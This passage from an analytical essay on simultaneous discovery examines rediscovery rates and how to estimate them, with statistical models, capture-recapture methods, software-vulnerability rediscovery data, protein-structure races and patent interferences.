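To find multiples among papers, Li and colleagues used a measure called the disruption index. For a given paper, it takes the number of later papers that cite it without citing its references, N_i, the number that cite both, N_j, and the number that cite only the references, N_k. The index is

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

A high value means that later researchers mostly cite the new paper and no longer the work it built on. Li and colleagues argue that such a paper has displaced its most-cited reference. They selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and an index above 0.2, then looked for groups that shared a most-cited reference. In one example from the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each published a paper reformulating Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Church with a notation for functions and Turing with an imaginary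 computing machine.

As a check, they looked at whether each highly disruptive paper belonged to the same field as the work it displaced. A paper and its most-cited reference shared a field 62 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for random pairings. That is good evidence that the two are related, but a field such as molecular biology contains many different problems, and two papers can displace the same predecessor by answering different questions.

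These groups could also show a long tail even if true multiples followed a Poisson distribution exactly, because a few papers attract vastly more citations than the rest. Those papers will have many successors whether or not the successors made the same discovery. The protein structures are more convincing evidence because the researchers compared the objects that teams had studied rather than the papers they cited.

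A long tail in the number of finders per idea doesn't establish either of Li and colleagues' conclusions, that multiples are "not independent" and that Merton was right to call breakthroughs inevitable. The finders may have worked independently on an idea that happened to be easy, and half of all ideas may have no finders even if a few have many.

### Does one discovery affect the next?

The question of independence goes back to 1983, when the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued in two papers that Simonton's model left out communication. According to Simonton, they thought a "negative contagious Poisson" model explained the lists better than a simple Poisson.

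In a contagious model, each discovery of an idea changes the chance of another. New finders arrive at a rate a when nobody has found the idea, and at a rate a + ck once k people have. If c is zero, earlier finds make no difference and the number of finders follows a Poisson distribution. If c is negative, each find makes the next less likely, as one would expect if news of a discovery puts others off, and large multiples are rarer than the Poisson model predicts. If c is positive, each find makes the next more likely and large multiples are more common.

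A positive c gives the negative binomial distribution, which Price mentions in a later paper as one of the commonly used contagious distributions. It describes positive contagion, and the "negative" in its name refers only to a piece of algebra.

Simonton replied in 1986 that the Poisson distribution is the contagious model with the contagion set to zero, and that the contagion estimated from the lists was very close to zero. In a Poisson distribution the mean equals the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread. His estimates of the two were so nearly equal that the Poisson and contagious models made almost the same predictions. A bigger problem for Brannigan and Wanner was that the contagion was slightly positive in all three collections, when their theory required it to be negative.

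Simonton has the stronger argument about the direction of the effect. Negative contagion would make the implied μ fall as one moved from doublets and triplets to quadruplets, but it rises in the usual breakdown of Merton's set. His claim that the effect is negligible is less convincing, because the numbers of large multiples are evidence against it.

The exchange also doesn't show that communication is unimportant, since news of a discovery keeps others from making it independently. Simonton accepted a version of this in another 1986 paper that used communication to explain why the discoveries in a multiple tend to fall close together in time. Few people make a discovery independently once word of it has spread, so most of those who do make it soon after the first.

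### Two explanations for the same counts

Positive contagion could happen even among discoveries that are meant to be independent. People who hear a rumour that somebody has solved a problem learn that it has a solution, even if they never learn what the solution is. Alternatively, some discoveries may be easier to make than others, with no discovery affecting any other, and this can produce exactly the same distribution.

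Suppose each idea has its own μ, and that the number of finders of any one idea follows a Poisson distribution. Suppose also that the values of μ vary across ideas according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities in which many values can be small and a few large. Its mean is m, and a second number, r, controls how unequal the ideas are, with a smaller r meaning more inequality. Averaging the Poisson formula over all the ideas gives

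P(k) = r(r + 1)…(r + k − 1) / k! × (1 − q)^r × q^k

where q = m / (r + m). For k = 0 the product at the front is just 1. This is the negative binomial. The contagious model leads to the same formula over an observation window of length one, with r = a/c and q = 1 − e^(−c). For any amount of positive contagion, there is therefore a mixture of easy and hard ideas that gives identical counts.

For example, 1,000 ideas might have an average of one finder each. In the contagious version, every idea starts with a rate of 0.69 finds per window, and each find raises that idea's rate by another 0.69. In the unequal version, finds don't affect each other, but 39 percent of ideas have a μ below 0.5 and 5 percent have a μ above 3.

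| Number of finders | Same μ for every idea | Each find makes another more likely | Some ideas are easier than others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 368 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 184 | 125 | 125 |
| 3 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| 4 | 15 | 31 | 31 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 31 | 31 |

Even a historian who knew how many people found each of the 1,000 ideas, including the 500 that nobody found, couldn't use these counts to tell contagion from unequal findability. The long tails in the real lists are therefore evidence against a single μ for every idea, but not evidence that discoveries influence each other. Unequal findability seems the more natural explanation for most of the tail, because ideas differ in difficulty and in how many people care about them. For example, far more people were looking for a steel that didn't rust than for Mendel's laws.

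When ideas differ in difficulty, an estimate of μ can also be misleading even if the Poisson model seems to fit. Suppose half of the 1,000 ideas are hard, with a μ of 0.2, and half are easy, with a μ of 1.8, so the true average is 1. On average there will be 142 doublets, 81 triplets and 36 quadruplets, and only about 8 of the doublets will come from the hard half. The ratio of triplets to doublets gives a μ of 1.7, and the ratio of quadruplets to triplets gives 1.8. Someone who had only the list of multiples would see that the two estimates nearly agree and conclude that one Poisson distribution fitted well. They would then estimate that people had missed about 18 percent of the ideas, when the true figure is 49 percent.

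The dates of the discoveries provide some further evidence. If finds encourage other finds, the later finders of an idea should arrive in quicker succession than the earlier ones. If ideas merely differ in difficulty, the finds should be spread evenly over the time when people were looking. This test works only if the background rate of discovery stays steady. The three rediscoveries of Mendel's laws in 1900 would look like contagion even if none of them encouraged the others. To separate the explanations, a researcher would also need to know, for example, how many teams were working on each idea at the time or whether they had heard that a rival was close.

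## What a rediscovery rate says about the number of searchers

Under the Poisson model, a measured rediscovery rate gives an estimate of μ, but the estimate can be several times too high if some ideas are much easier to find than others.

### From a rate to μ

The formula for the share, 1 − μ / (e^μ − 1), has no simple inverse, but a computer can find the μ that matches a measured rate. For low rates, μ is roughly twice the rate. If all ideas are equally findable, a rate of 3 percent implies a μ of about 0.06, a rate of 13 percent implies 0.27, and a rate of one third implies 0.76. Even at the highest of these rates, the average idea has less than one finder, and people miss about 47 percent of ideas.

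Small samples leave a wide range of possible values for μ. In the invented example of a company with 20 logged flaws, two had a second finder, a rate of 10 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1 to 32 percent, so μ could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72.

A μ of 0.76 could come from 760 people with a one-in-1,000 chance each or from 76 more capable people with a one-in-100 chance each. The number of findable ideas matters just as much. If 1,000 searchers each make one find a year, at random among 16,500 ideas, μ is 0.06 and about 3 percent of discoveries are multiples. If there are only 1,300 ideas to find, one third of the same people's discoveries are multiples. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* makes this point about two groups hunting for software bugs, who find the same bugs more often when the space they are searching is smaller.

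Critics of a high rate can therefore accept the count and still dispute what caused it. *Did not ever look at the data* (2017), a hostile blog post about the first version of Herr and colleagues' paper, attributed much of their rate to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs and watch for crashes. The post said that fuzzers have strange effects on bug-tracking systems, and the paper had mistakenly counted some automated repeats. But fuzzers could also raise the true rate, since people who run similar fuzzers on the same program tend to find the same flaws. The post gave no figures for the size of either effect.

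### Found ideas come mostly from crowded places

Inverting the formula can go badly wrong when findability is unequal. Suppose that 90 percent of ideas are obscure, with a μ of 0.05, and 10 percent are popular, with a μ of 2. For 10,000 ideas, the Poisson model predicts these numbers:

| | Obscure ideas | Popular ideas | All ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Found by anyone | 439 | 865 | 1,304 |
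| Found by two or more | 11 | 594 | 605 |
| Multiples as a share of found ideas | 2% | 69% | 46% |

A researcher who measured the overall rate of 46 percent and assumed that every idea was equally easy to find would estimate μ at about 1.14, more than four times the true average of 0.245. The researcher would also conclude that people had missed 32 percent of the ideas, when they had missed 87 percent.

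The error arises because the calculation includes only ideas that somebody found. Popular ideas make up a tenth of the pool but two thirds of the discoveries and 98 percent of the multiples. Among the 1,304 ideas that somebody found, the average μ is about 1.34, so an estimate of 1.14 fairly describes how crowded the search is around the ideas that people find. The estimate is useful to a scientist who has just made a discovery and wonders whether a rival has made it too, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how thoroughly people had searched the whole field.

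More extreme inequality can instead make the estimate too low. If the popular ideas had a μ of 40, the true average would be about 4, but the formula would return only 2.1, because it counts an idea with 40 finders as one multiple, the same as an idea with two. Gaps this large occur in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. Clancy reports that the most popular cluster of related proteins in one dataset had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster.

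### Estimating the pool from the overlap

Biologists have a similar problem when they count frogs in a pond, because they see only the frogs they catch. Their usual solution is *capture and recapture*, which compares two catches. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed using it to estimate how many undiscovered flaws a piece of software contains. In his example, somebody catches 41 frogs, bands them and lets them go. A week later the same person catches 62 frogs and finds bands on six. If the banded frogs have mixed evenly with the rest, they should make up the same share of the pond as of the second catch. With N frogs in the pond, 41/N is about 6/62, so

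N ≈ 41 × 62 / 6 ≈ 424

The pool is roughly the first count times the second, divided by the overlap. Geer recommends adding one to each of the three numbers before calculating, then subtracting one from the result, which gives 377. This adjustment matters most when the overlap is small, and it avoids dividing by zero when there is none. A small overlap also makes the estimate unstable. With four banded frogs in the second catch, the simple formula would give 635, and with nine, 282.

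For discoveries, findable ideas take the place of frogs, and the two catches are the ideas found by two teams that can't see each other's results. The second team found six of the first team's 41 ideas, so its chance of finding an idea is about 15 percent. The first team found six of the second team's 62, so its chance is about 10 percent. We can calculate these individual chances, which a rediscovery rate alone doesn't give, because we know exactly who was searching.

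The example also shows that the Poisson formula underestimates μ when there are few searchers. The two teams found 97 different ideas between them, six of them twice, so the rediscovery rate is 6 percent and the formula gives a μ of 0.13. The actual average is 103 finds over 424 ideas, or 0.24. The formula assumes many searchers, but each team here has only one possible rival. When n equally able searchers each have a small chance of finding a given idea, the share of multiples is about (1 − 1/n) × μ/2. The formula's estimate of μ is therefore about half the true value with two teams, and about 10 percent too low with ten.

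Capture and recapture doesn't solve the problem that some things are easier to find than others, because it assumes that all are equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and two teams each have a 50 percent chance of finding any of the 100 easy ones and a 5 percent chance of finding any of the 900 hard ones. Each team will find about 95 flaws, and they will have about 27 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives an estimate of about 330 flaws, a third of the true number.

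Geer repeats a remedy from Vander Wiel and Votta's 1993 study of design reviews at Bell Labs, which is to sort the flaws by difficulty and estimate each group separately. In this example that works on average, giving 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones. But the teams would share only about two of the hard flaws. If they happened to share one, the estimate for that group would be 2,025, and if they shared four, it would be 506. Sorting ideas by difficulty is also hard when nobody has found most of them.

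Shared methods shrink the estimate in much the same way, because two teams that use the same tool tend to find and miss the same things. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a blog post on AI and software security, predicts that attackers and defenders who review the same code with the same AI model will find strongly correlated sets of flaws. It also describes attackers deliberately looking at code that defenders are known not to have fuzzed. Such specialisation reduces the overlap and makes the pool look too large. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that wrongly assuming equal catchability can bias an estimate in either direction.

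Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how many people have a disease. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviewed studies that compared a hospital database with other records, such as mandatory disease reports. The hospital doctors who entered the diagnoses were often also responsible for reporting cases to the other sources, so a case in one list was more likely to be in the other. This would make the estimated number of cases too low. The review recommends using at least three sources, but found only one study that used three.

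A third list helps because two lists provide only three counts: the ideas on the first list alone, on the second alone and on both. Estimating the size of the pool and each team's chance of finding an idea uses all three counts, leaving none to check whether the teams were independent. Three lists provide seven counts, which is enough to check whether any two teams overlap more than independent teams would. We still couldn't detect the kinds of ideas that all three teams miss.

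A more cautious approach is to look for a minimum. The most widely used one, from the statistician Anne Chao, needs only the number of items seen exactly once, f₁, and exactly twice, f₂. The number of unseen items should be at least about

f₁² / (2f₂)

Under a single Poisson distribution, this equals the expected number of unseen items. With unequal findability it is only a lower bound, and *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) warns that it can be far below the true number. In the example with 10,000 ideas, 699 have one finder and 281 have two, so the bound is about 870, but about 8,700 ideas were missed.

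No formula can fully correct for this, because an idea that almost nobody could find will rarely appear in the counts. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) shows that estimates of the whole pool become unreliable when many of its members have a near-zero chance of capture. It proposes estimating only the number of members whose chance is above some threshold. For discoveries, that would mean estimating how many ideas a typical team has at least, say, a 1 percent chance of finding.

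### From rates to lead times

A rediscovery rate can also say how long the first finder's lead is likely to be, if we know the observation window. Let h be the chance per year that somebody else makes the discovery, and suppose it stays constant. Divide t years into n short intervals. The chance that nobody makes the discovery in one interval is 1 − ht/n, and the chance that nobody does in any of them is (1 − ht/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−ht). The share of discoveries that somebody repeats within t years is therefore

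1 − e^(−ht)

and the mean wait for the next finder is 1/h. Each independent searcher adds to h, so doubling the number of equally able rivals halves the mean wait.

| Share found again within a year | h per year | Median wait | Mean wait | Still not found again after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 | 23 years | 33 years | 54% |
| 13% | 0.14 | 5 years | 7 years | 6% |
| One third | 0.41 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | Under 0.1% |

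Clancy makes a similar calculation for a scientist who drops a project. If the chance that a rival publishes the idea is 2 to 3 percent a year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will have published it 20 years later. At 10 percent a year, that chance falls to 12 percent. If 2 to 3 percent is instead the chance of being beaten over a two-year project, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after 20 years is 74 to 82 percent.

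A rate is therefore hard to interpret without its window. If 13 percent of discoveries have a second finder within 30 days, the mean wait is about seven months, whereas a one-year window would make it about seven years. The start of the window also matters. The lead-time formula starts it at the first find, so a rate of 13 percent means an average of 0.14 further finds per window. Price's model instead counts everyone who finds an idea during a fixed period that begins before anyone has found it. The first finder arrives about halfway through on average, which leaves only half the period for a second, so the same 13 percent implies a μ of 0.27. Using the wrong formula would give an error of about a factor of two.

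Waiting times are harder to measure when many of the discoveries have not yet been repeated. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied 127 exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, from a private group that kept most of its finds secret. Some of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the study ended, and leaving them out would have made the typical wait look too short. The study therefore used survival analysis, a method from medicine that counts each flaw as at risk of becoming public for as long as it was observed. It estimated that a quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter lasted more than 9.53 years. The mean, which required extrapolation, was 6.9 years.

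A constant chance of discovery each year fits these waits fairly well. With a mean of 6.9 years, it predicts that people find a quarter of the flaws within 2.0 years, half within 4.8 and three quarters within 9.6. The actual start is somewhat faster, as it would be if some flaws were easier to find than others, because people would find the easy ones first and leave the hard ones.

Other figures from the same work fit less well. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* gives the risk of independent discovery as under 1 percent for 90 days and 5.7 percent for a year, although 40 percent of the group's flaws became public over the life of the data. In the formula, 5.7 percent a year implies a mean wait of 17 years, more than twice the 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart estimated. The 5.7 percent and the 6.9 years probably come from different calculations, so treating 5.7 percent as a constant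 yearly chance would be a mistake.

In other records, the chance of rediscovery varies over the window. For Android and Chrome, Herr and colleagues found more than 60 percent of rediscoveries in the first month after the original disclosure. At a low, steady rate over a full year, the first month would contain about 8 percent. Some of the bunching may have occurred because the maker released a fix, which closed the window early.

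### Missing finders and false ones

Early announcements hide later finders, so the formula underestimates how crowded the search is and overestimates the pool of ideas. If early announcements turned half of the multiples in Price's orchard of 1,000 apples into apparent singletons, the rate would fall from 42 to 21 percent. The formula would then give a μ of 0.45, less than half the true value, and a pool of about 1,700 apples instead of 1,000.

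A similar pattern appears in population surveys when many animals or people are recorded only once. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Semiparametric empirical likelihood inference for abundance from one-inflated capture-recapture data* that an excess of single captures makes population estimates too high. They add a term for the excess to their model and test for it, using records of birds in Hong Kong and drug users in Bangkok. The same correction might work for forestalled multiples, but a historian would need to know how many discoveries were made only once because publication stopped other searchers.

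The rediscovery rate can stay the same even when a field becomes more crowded. If twice as many people start working on a problem, h doubles. If they also publish twice as fast because they are afraid of being beaten, t halves, and the rate of 1 − e^(−ht) does not change. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) suggests something like this for AI, where it found far fewer simultaneous discoveries than an earlier study had found in physics. AI researchers post their papers online quickly, so a team that might have made a parallel discovery may cite a rival's paper instead. A low rate in such a field is weak evidence that few people are searching.

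Geer describes another method that suits published discoveries better, because it doesn't need anyone to find the same thing twice. Somebody catches frogs for a fixed time and removes them, then hunts again for the same length of time. If the first hunt yields 78 frogs and the second 57, the catch has fallen by 27 percent, which suggests that the first hunt removed 27 percent of the frogs and that there were about 290 to begin with. Software fixes remove flaws in a similar way, and if the rate of fixes never slowed, that would suggest that a great many flaws were left. The method assumes that nothing replaces what is removed, which is doubtful for science, where each discovery can make others possible, as Ogburn argued about the cultural base.

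The count also misses anyone who finds the same flaw and keeps quiet, such as a spy agency, because Ablon and Bogart could see only when a flaw became public. Lawfare notes that what they measured doesn't quite match the question that most concerns critics.

Leaks and copying raise the apparent rediscovery rate, because they create second finders who never made the discovery themselves. In July 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software, after a researcher had found the problem in May. SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* reported that Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative believed details had leaked from a programme in which Microsoft gives security companies about two weeks' notice of its fixes. *Microsoft investigates potential leak in cybersecurity alert system* (2025) reported that the company was investigating.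 The case is a multiple if the attackers found the flaws themselves and a singleton with a copy if they used leaked details, but the dates alone can't show which.

When the overlap is small, a few false matches can change the estimate a lot. Suppose Geer's numbers described two teams' finds, and two of the six matches were copies. Removing the copies leaves 60 finds for the second team and an overlap of four, which raises the estimated pool from 424 to 615.

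### A short lead and a small discovery

When many people are close to an idea, the first to find it is likely to have only a short lead, so someone else would soon have found it anyway. The length of that lead doesn't measure the idea's value. Calculus and natural selection were each discovered independently by two people, and both are among the most important discoveries in history.

Discoveries made independently more than once may on average be more important than those made only once. Clancy reports that papers on protein structures received about 26 citations over the next five years when more than one team had worked out the structure, compared with 17 when only one team had. Citations are a rough measure of importance, but the difference fits Potter's suspicion about major inventions.

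The first finder's contribution depends on both the value of the discovery and the length of the lead. Suppose a new drug saves 10,000 lives a year and a rival team would have found it six months later. By finding it first, the discoverers save about 5,000 people. Another drug saves only 100 lives a year, but nobody else would have found it for 20 years, so its discoverers save about 2,000. The first team contributes more despite its shorter lead. If its rivals had been only a month behind, the first team would have saved about 830 people, fewer than the second team, even though its drug would be just as valuable.

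Some of the largest contributions probably come from ideas whose importance is clear only afterwards. Clancy thinks progress is most fragile with these ideas, because a long time may pass before anyone else discovers them. In a count of finders, such a discovery is a singleton, just like a trivial result that nobody else thought worth looking for.

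## Counts from scientists, papers and patents

Surveys of scientists, an archive of protein structures and US patent office files all include work with only one known finder, so they can be used to estimate rates of simultaneous discovery, which historical lists can't. The rates range from 0.02 percent to 37 percent, and most are below 10 percent. Much of the variation comes from what each study counted and how much time a second finder had to appear.

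### What scientists said in 1966

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether another scientist had ever beaten them to publishing a discovery. He reported the answers in *Competition in Science* (1974). According to Clancy, 1,947 academics took part. Of these, 63 percent said it had happened to them at least once, and 16 percent more than once.

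Those are totals for whole careers, so they are a poor guide to the risk to any one piece of work. Hagstrom also asked how worried people were about their current research, and 1.2 percent answered that somebody had already beaten them to it. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through a project and that the risk is the same throughout, which doubles the figure to about 2.5 percent per project.

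That estimate depends on only about 23 people, 1.2 percent of 1,947. Sampling error alone would allow anything from about 1.5 to 3.5 percent per project. The true figure may well be higher, since scientists who learn that a rival has published may drop the project and stop thinking of it as current research. The career totals also suggest a higher figure. At 2.5 percent per project, a scientist would need about 39 projects to reach a 63 percent chance of losing at least one race. A scientist with 20 projects would need a risk of about 5 percent on each to reach the same chance.

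However, only 16 percent of scientists in the survey reported two or more such losses. If the losses struck at random, and 63 percent of scientists had suffered at least one, about 26 percent should have suffered two or more. Differences between fields should push that expected figure higher, because people in crowded fields would lose repeatedly. Perhaps scientists moved to less crowded topics after a first loss, or remembered only the worst one. Either way, the career answers are a rough guide.

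### Rival teams in the Protein Data Bank

Structural biology has a much better record. To work out a protein's shape, researchers usually crystallize the protein, expose the crystals to X-rays and fit a model to the resulting pattern. Journals require them to upload the structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before the paper appears. The structure stays hidden until publication, usually for two to six months. If no paper appears, the archive releases the structure after a year, so the record also includes structures that were never published in a paper.

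Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these dates to find teams that had finished the same work without seeing each other's results. They counted a race whenever a second team deposited its structure before the first team's became public. They treated two proteins as the same if at least half of their amino acid sequence matched.

In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure first, on 27 March 2013, and the Leiden team followed a week later. Irvine's structure became public in June, while the Leiden paper was still under review. In a note added to their paper, the Leiden researchers wrote that both teams had found essentially the same arrangement of the two proteins.

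Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. A companion paper, Hill and Stein (2025), *Race to the Bottom*, looked only at the first structure that anyone released for each protein. As with Price's apples, the rate depends on what one takes a share of:

| What the rate describes | Rate |
|---|---|
| Deposits that were in a race, won or lost (3,279 of 67,297) | 4.9% |
| Chance that a rival's structure came out first, for any deposit | 2.9% |
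| The same chance, for projects resembling those in the top three journals | 8.1% |
| First structures of a protein that had a racing rival | 7% |

The 2.9 percent is the chance that a team with a finished structure loses a race, though Clancy gives it as the share of proteins with more than one finder. A 2020 draft by Hill and Stein already gave about 3 percent for that chance and 5 percent for the share of deposits in races. The 7 percent is the best estimate of the share of discoveries that are multiples, because it leaves out repeat structures of proteins whose shape was already public.

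Even the 7 percent leaves out some of the clearest cases of simultaneous discovery. Hill and Stein dropped races in which the two structures came out less than two weeks apart, and cases where a journal published the two papers together. Excluding these ties made sense because they wanted to compare winners with losers.

The count also leaves out teams that were still working. Hill and Stein could identify some of these because most deposits record when the team collected its X-ray data. Among the races with usable dates, 979 losing teams had already deposited when the winner's structure came out, and another 1,778 had collected their data but not yet deposited. Including the second group nearly triples the number of losing teams, and still omits any that gave up before depositing. These 1,778 teams were certainly searching near the idea, and the rate is meant to indicate how many teams were.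 They aren't independent finders, though, because many of them used the winner's structure to help finish their own.

Losing a race does less harm than scientists tend to think. About 85 percent of losing projects still led to a publication, and those papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners' papers, which gives the loser 44 percent of the citations in a typical pair. The citation penalty grows with the delay, from nothing when the structures come out within a month of each other to about half when the gap is eight months.

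Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 percent on average. The question described a very promising project, so the fairest comparison is with the 8.1 percent, and their guess is still more than three times as high. Hill and Stein allow that the biologists may have had looser kinds of overlap in mind, such as a rival paper on the same protein that doesn't report its structure. Even so, the gap is a problem for using scientists' worries as evidence of crowding, as Merton did, because a field in which people constantly fear being beaten may have far fewer close rivals than they imagine.

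### New words and shared citations

Few other fields have a list of problems as clear as the list of proteins with unknown shapes, so researchers have looked for indirect signs that two papers contain the same idea, such as a new technical term. Clancy describes a 2020 study in which Painter and colleagues examined evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary theory to health and disease. They built a dictionary of the technical words in the field's papers from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new ones in papers from 2007 to 2011. Most of the new words already existed in other disciplines, so a new word usually meant that somebody had brought in an outside idea.

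Of the 3,488 new words that authors used again in a later year, 197 (5.6 percent) had first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate of independent discovery is nearer 2 or 3 percent, because some of the 197 come from one author publishing two papers. Two groups could also borrow the same word for different purposes. But the count misses a word that appears in one paper in December and another in January, even if the authors had never heard of each other. If a word is first used halfway through a year, a second group has only six months to use it and be counted.

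Shared citations are another sign of simultaneous discovery. The sociologist Susan Cozzens observed in 1989 that when two teams make the same discovery, later papers tend to cite both. Building on this, Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, wrote a program to find pairs of papers that later papers repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets. According to Clancy, it found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The papers in each pair were closely similar in wording and came out at nearly the same time, often back to back in the same issue.

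Most of the 29.3 million papers could never have qualified, so dividing 10,927 pairs by that total, which gives about 0.04 percent, understates the rate among papers that could. Each paper in a pair needed at least five citations, and the program had to be able to read the full text of at least three papers that cited both. Nobody has reported how many papers met these conditions. Clancy argues that if at least one paper in 100 did, the rate must be well below 3 percent. But one in 100 would be 293,000 papers, which gives a rate of 3.7 percent. If one in ten qualified, the rate would be about 0.4 percent. The pairs therefore show that there are many recent multiples, but their rate remains unknown.

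Bikard built the collection to allow the equivalent of twin studies, not to measure a rate. Researchers can compare cases where the idea is the same but the circumstances differ, and ask why one version succeeds. His method is good at finding the joint publications that Hill and Stein dropped, but it often misses the loser who publishes eight months late and gets half the citations.

### Patents

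Patents give both the lowest and the highest rates. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office could open an interference, a proceeding to decide who had invented it first. In a 2020 study that Clancy describes, Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014.

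Clancy compares the 1,329 disputes with the roughly 6.3 million successful applications filed between 1996 and 2012, allowing a couple of years for each dispute, and gets 0.02 percent. Each dispute involves at least two applicants, so the share of applications affected is at least twice that. Some of the disputes weren't true multiples, since the patent office ruled in 3.5 percent of cases that the claims didn't conflict, and others ended without any finding.

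None of these adjustments brings the rate close to the one for protein structures, but the two rates measure different things. The archive contains every finished structure, whether or not its authors wanted to dispute priority. An interference decision exists only if both parties applied for patents, somebody noticed the conflict, and the case reached a decision. An inventor who saw that a rival was ahead might never apply. The 0.02 percent is therefore better read as the frequency of formal disputes.

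Rejected patent applications give a broader count. When examiners reject a claim because it isn't new, they cite the earlier patent that covers it. Clancy reports that Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) studied 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners used just over 200,000 of them, about 14 percent, to reject applications filed between 2008 and 2017.

Fourteen percent overstates the rate of reinvention because it includes a lot of overlap that isn't reinvention. A patent contains many separate claims, and an examiner may reject only one or two. Applicants also have a reason to claim too much at first and narrow their claims when the examiner objects. And since the earlier patents were all public, some applicants may have read one and tried to patent a small variation. But overlaps became somewhat rarer when the office began publishing pending applications earlier, so not all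 applicants had read the earlier patents.

Clancy tries to remove the partial overlaps with figures from another large set of applications. Examiners rejected 56 percent of those applications for lack of novelty at some stage, and 32 percent never became patents. Even if lack of novelty caused all of those failures, only 57 percent of the applications rejected for it (32 out of 56) never became patents. Taking 57 percent of 14 percent gives 8 percent of patents reinvented over about a decade.

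He presents this as an upper limit, but it isn't quite one, because an examiner can use the same patent against several applications, and a patent used three times has more than a 57 percent chance of defeating at least one. He also notes that many would-be inventors search the records, find the patent and never apply, so the figure doesn't count them. The 8 percent is a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude, but probably no more than that.

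Rates are much higher where many companies work on the same published list of problems. In *The determinants of parallel invention*, Kang and Bekkers (2022) studied the engineers who write technical standards for mobile phone networks. Patents on technology that every phone must use are extremely valuable, so companies race to file them. Kang and Bekkers collected 14,510 US patent applications that companies had declared potentially essential to the standards, and looked for pairs in which an examiner had used one application to block the other because the later invention was either not new or an obvious step from the earlier one.

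They identified 5,347 applications with such blocking relationships, or 37 percent. That figure is compatible with their statistical analysis, which covers only 2008 to early 2010 and in which only about 0.01 percent of pairs have a blocking link. The analysis included about 12.9 million pairs, roughly the number produced by pairing 5,000 applications with each other. About 1,300 of the pairs were linked, so there was one blocking partner for every two applications on average. Comparing every application with every other produces so many pairs that the linked share is tiny even in a crowded field.

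Like the 14 percent, the 37 percent includes partial overlaps, and it also includes obvious steps, so it isn't a clean rate of multiples. Still, it suggests that a single rate for patents hides enormous differences between fields.

Kang and Bekkers mainly studied why inventors come up with the same thing. The engineers they studied met about every two months, and every company could see from the minutes which problems needed solving next. Two applications filed after the same meeting were about 0.01 percentage points more likely to have a blocking link, an increase as large as the average rate. The increase was even larger when the inventors had both attended the meeting. On a separate measure, which used a language model to compare the text of the claims, attendance had at least about ten times the effect of shared minutes.

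Kang and Bekkers conclude that shared information and conversation both lead people to the same inventions. The effect of shared information is easy to believe. The effect of conversation is harder to establish from meeting attendance, because a company sends the engineers who work on the topics under discussion, and those engineers would probably have filed similar patents even if they had never spoken. Kang and Bekkers knew who attended but not who talked to whom, and they acknowledge that they couldn't detect stolen ideas. The shared agenda matters more for estimating the number of searchers, because a list of open problems leads people working independently to the same inventions. A high rate of simultaneous invention can therefore come from the list as well as from the number of people searching.

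### Promising ideas attract more teams

All these rates are averages over ideas that differ greatly in importance. Potter suspected that important inventions have more finders because they attract more searchers, but a historian who already knows which inventions mattered can't easily test this. Hill and Stein could test it because they estimated how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure.

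*Race to the Bottom* predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein structure, using only facts available beforehand, such as the protein's source organism, the gene that produces it and how many papers already discussed it. It then checked which proteins had been in races. The most promising proteins by this measure had a racing rival more than 10 percent of the time, and the least promising less than 6 percent. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research, reports that in another of the researchers' comparisons, proteins near the top of the scale attracted 30 percent more deposits than those near the bottom.

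A higher rate can mean more searchers or an easier problem, and some evidence helps distinguish the two here. Hill and Stein adjusted for the size and complexity of each protein, which strongly predict how good the finished structure will be, and the link between promise and racing didn't change. Human proteins, which are more useful for medicine, were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race than proteins from other organisms, but only slightly less complex on average. So most of the gap is probably due to more teams rather than easier proteins.

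Promise and crowding are linked, but the direction of cause is less certain. Hill and Stein used the number of earlier papers on a protein to help predict its citations. A protein that hundreds of people already study will attract many citations partly because so many people can cite it. Some of what Hill and Stein call promise may therefore reflect the existing crowd, which means that crowding can also create promise.

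The gap is also modest, and even among the most promising proteins, nearly nine in ten had no rival at the finishing stage. One reason is that the predictions are imprecise, and a more accurate measure of promise would probably show a steeper rise. Another is that teams working on promising proteins hurry. They took over two months less to go from collecting the data to depositing the structure, and their structures were of lower quality. Publishing sooner gives rivals less time to finish independently, so the race rate may understate how many teams work on the best problems.

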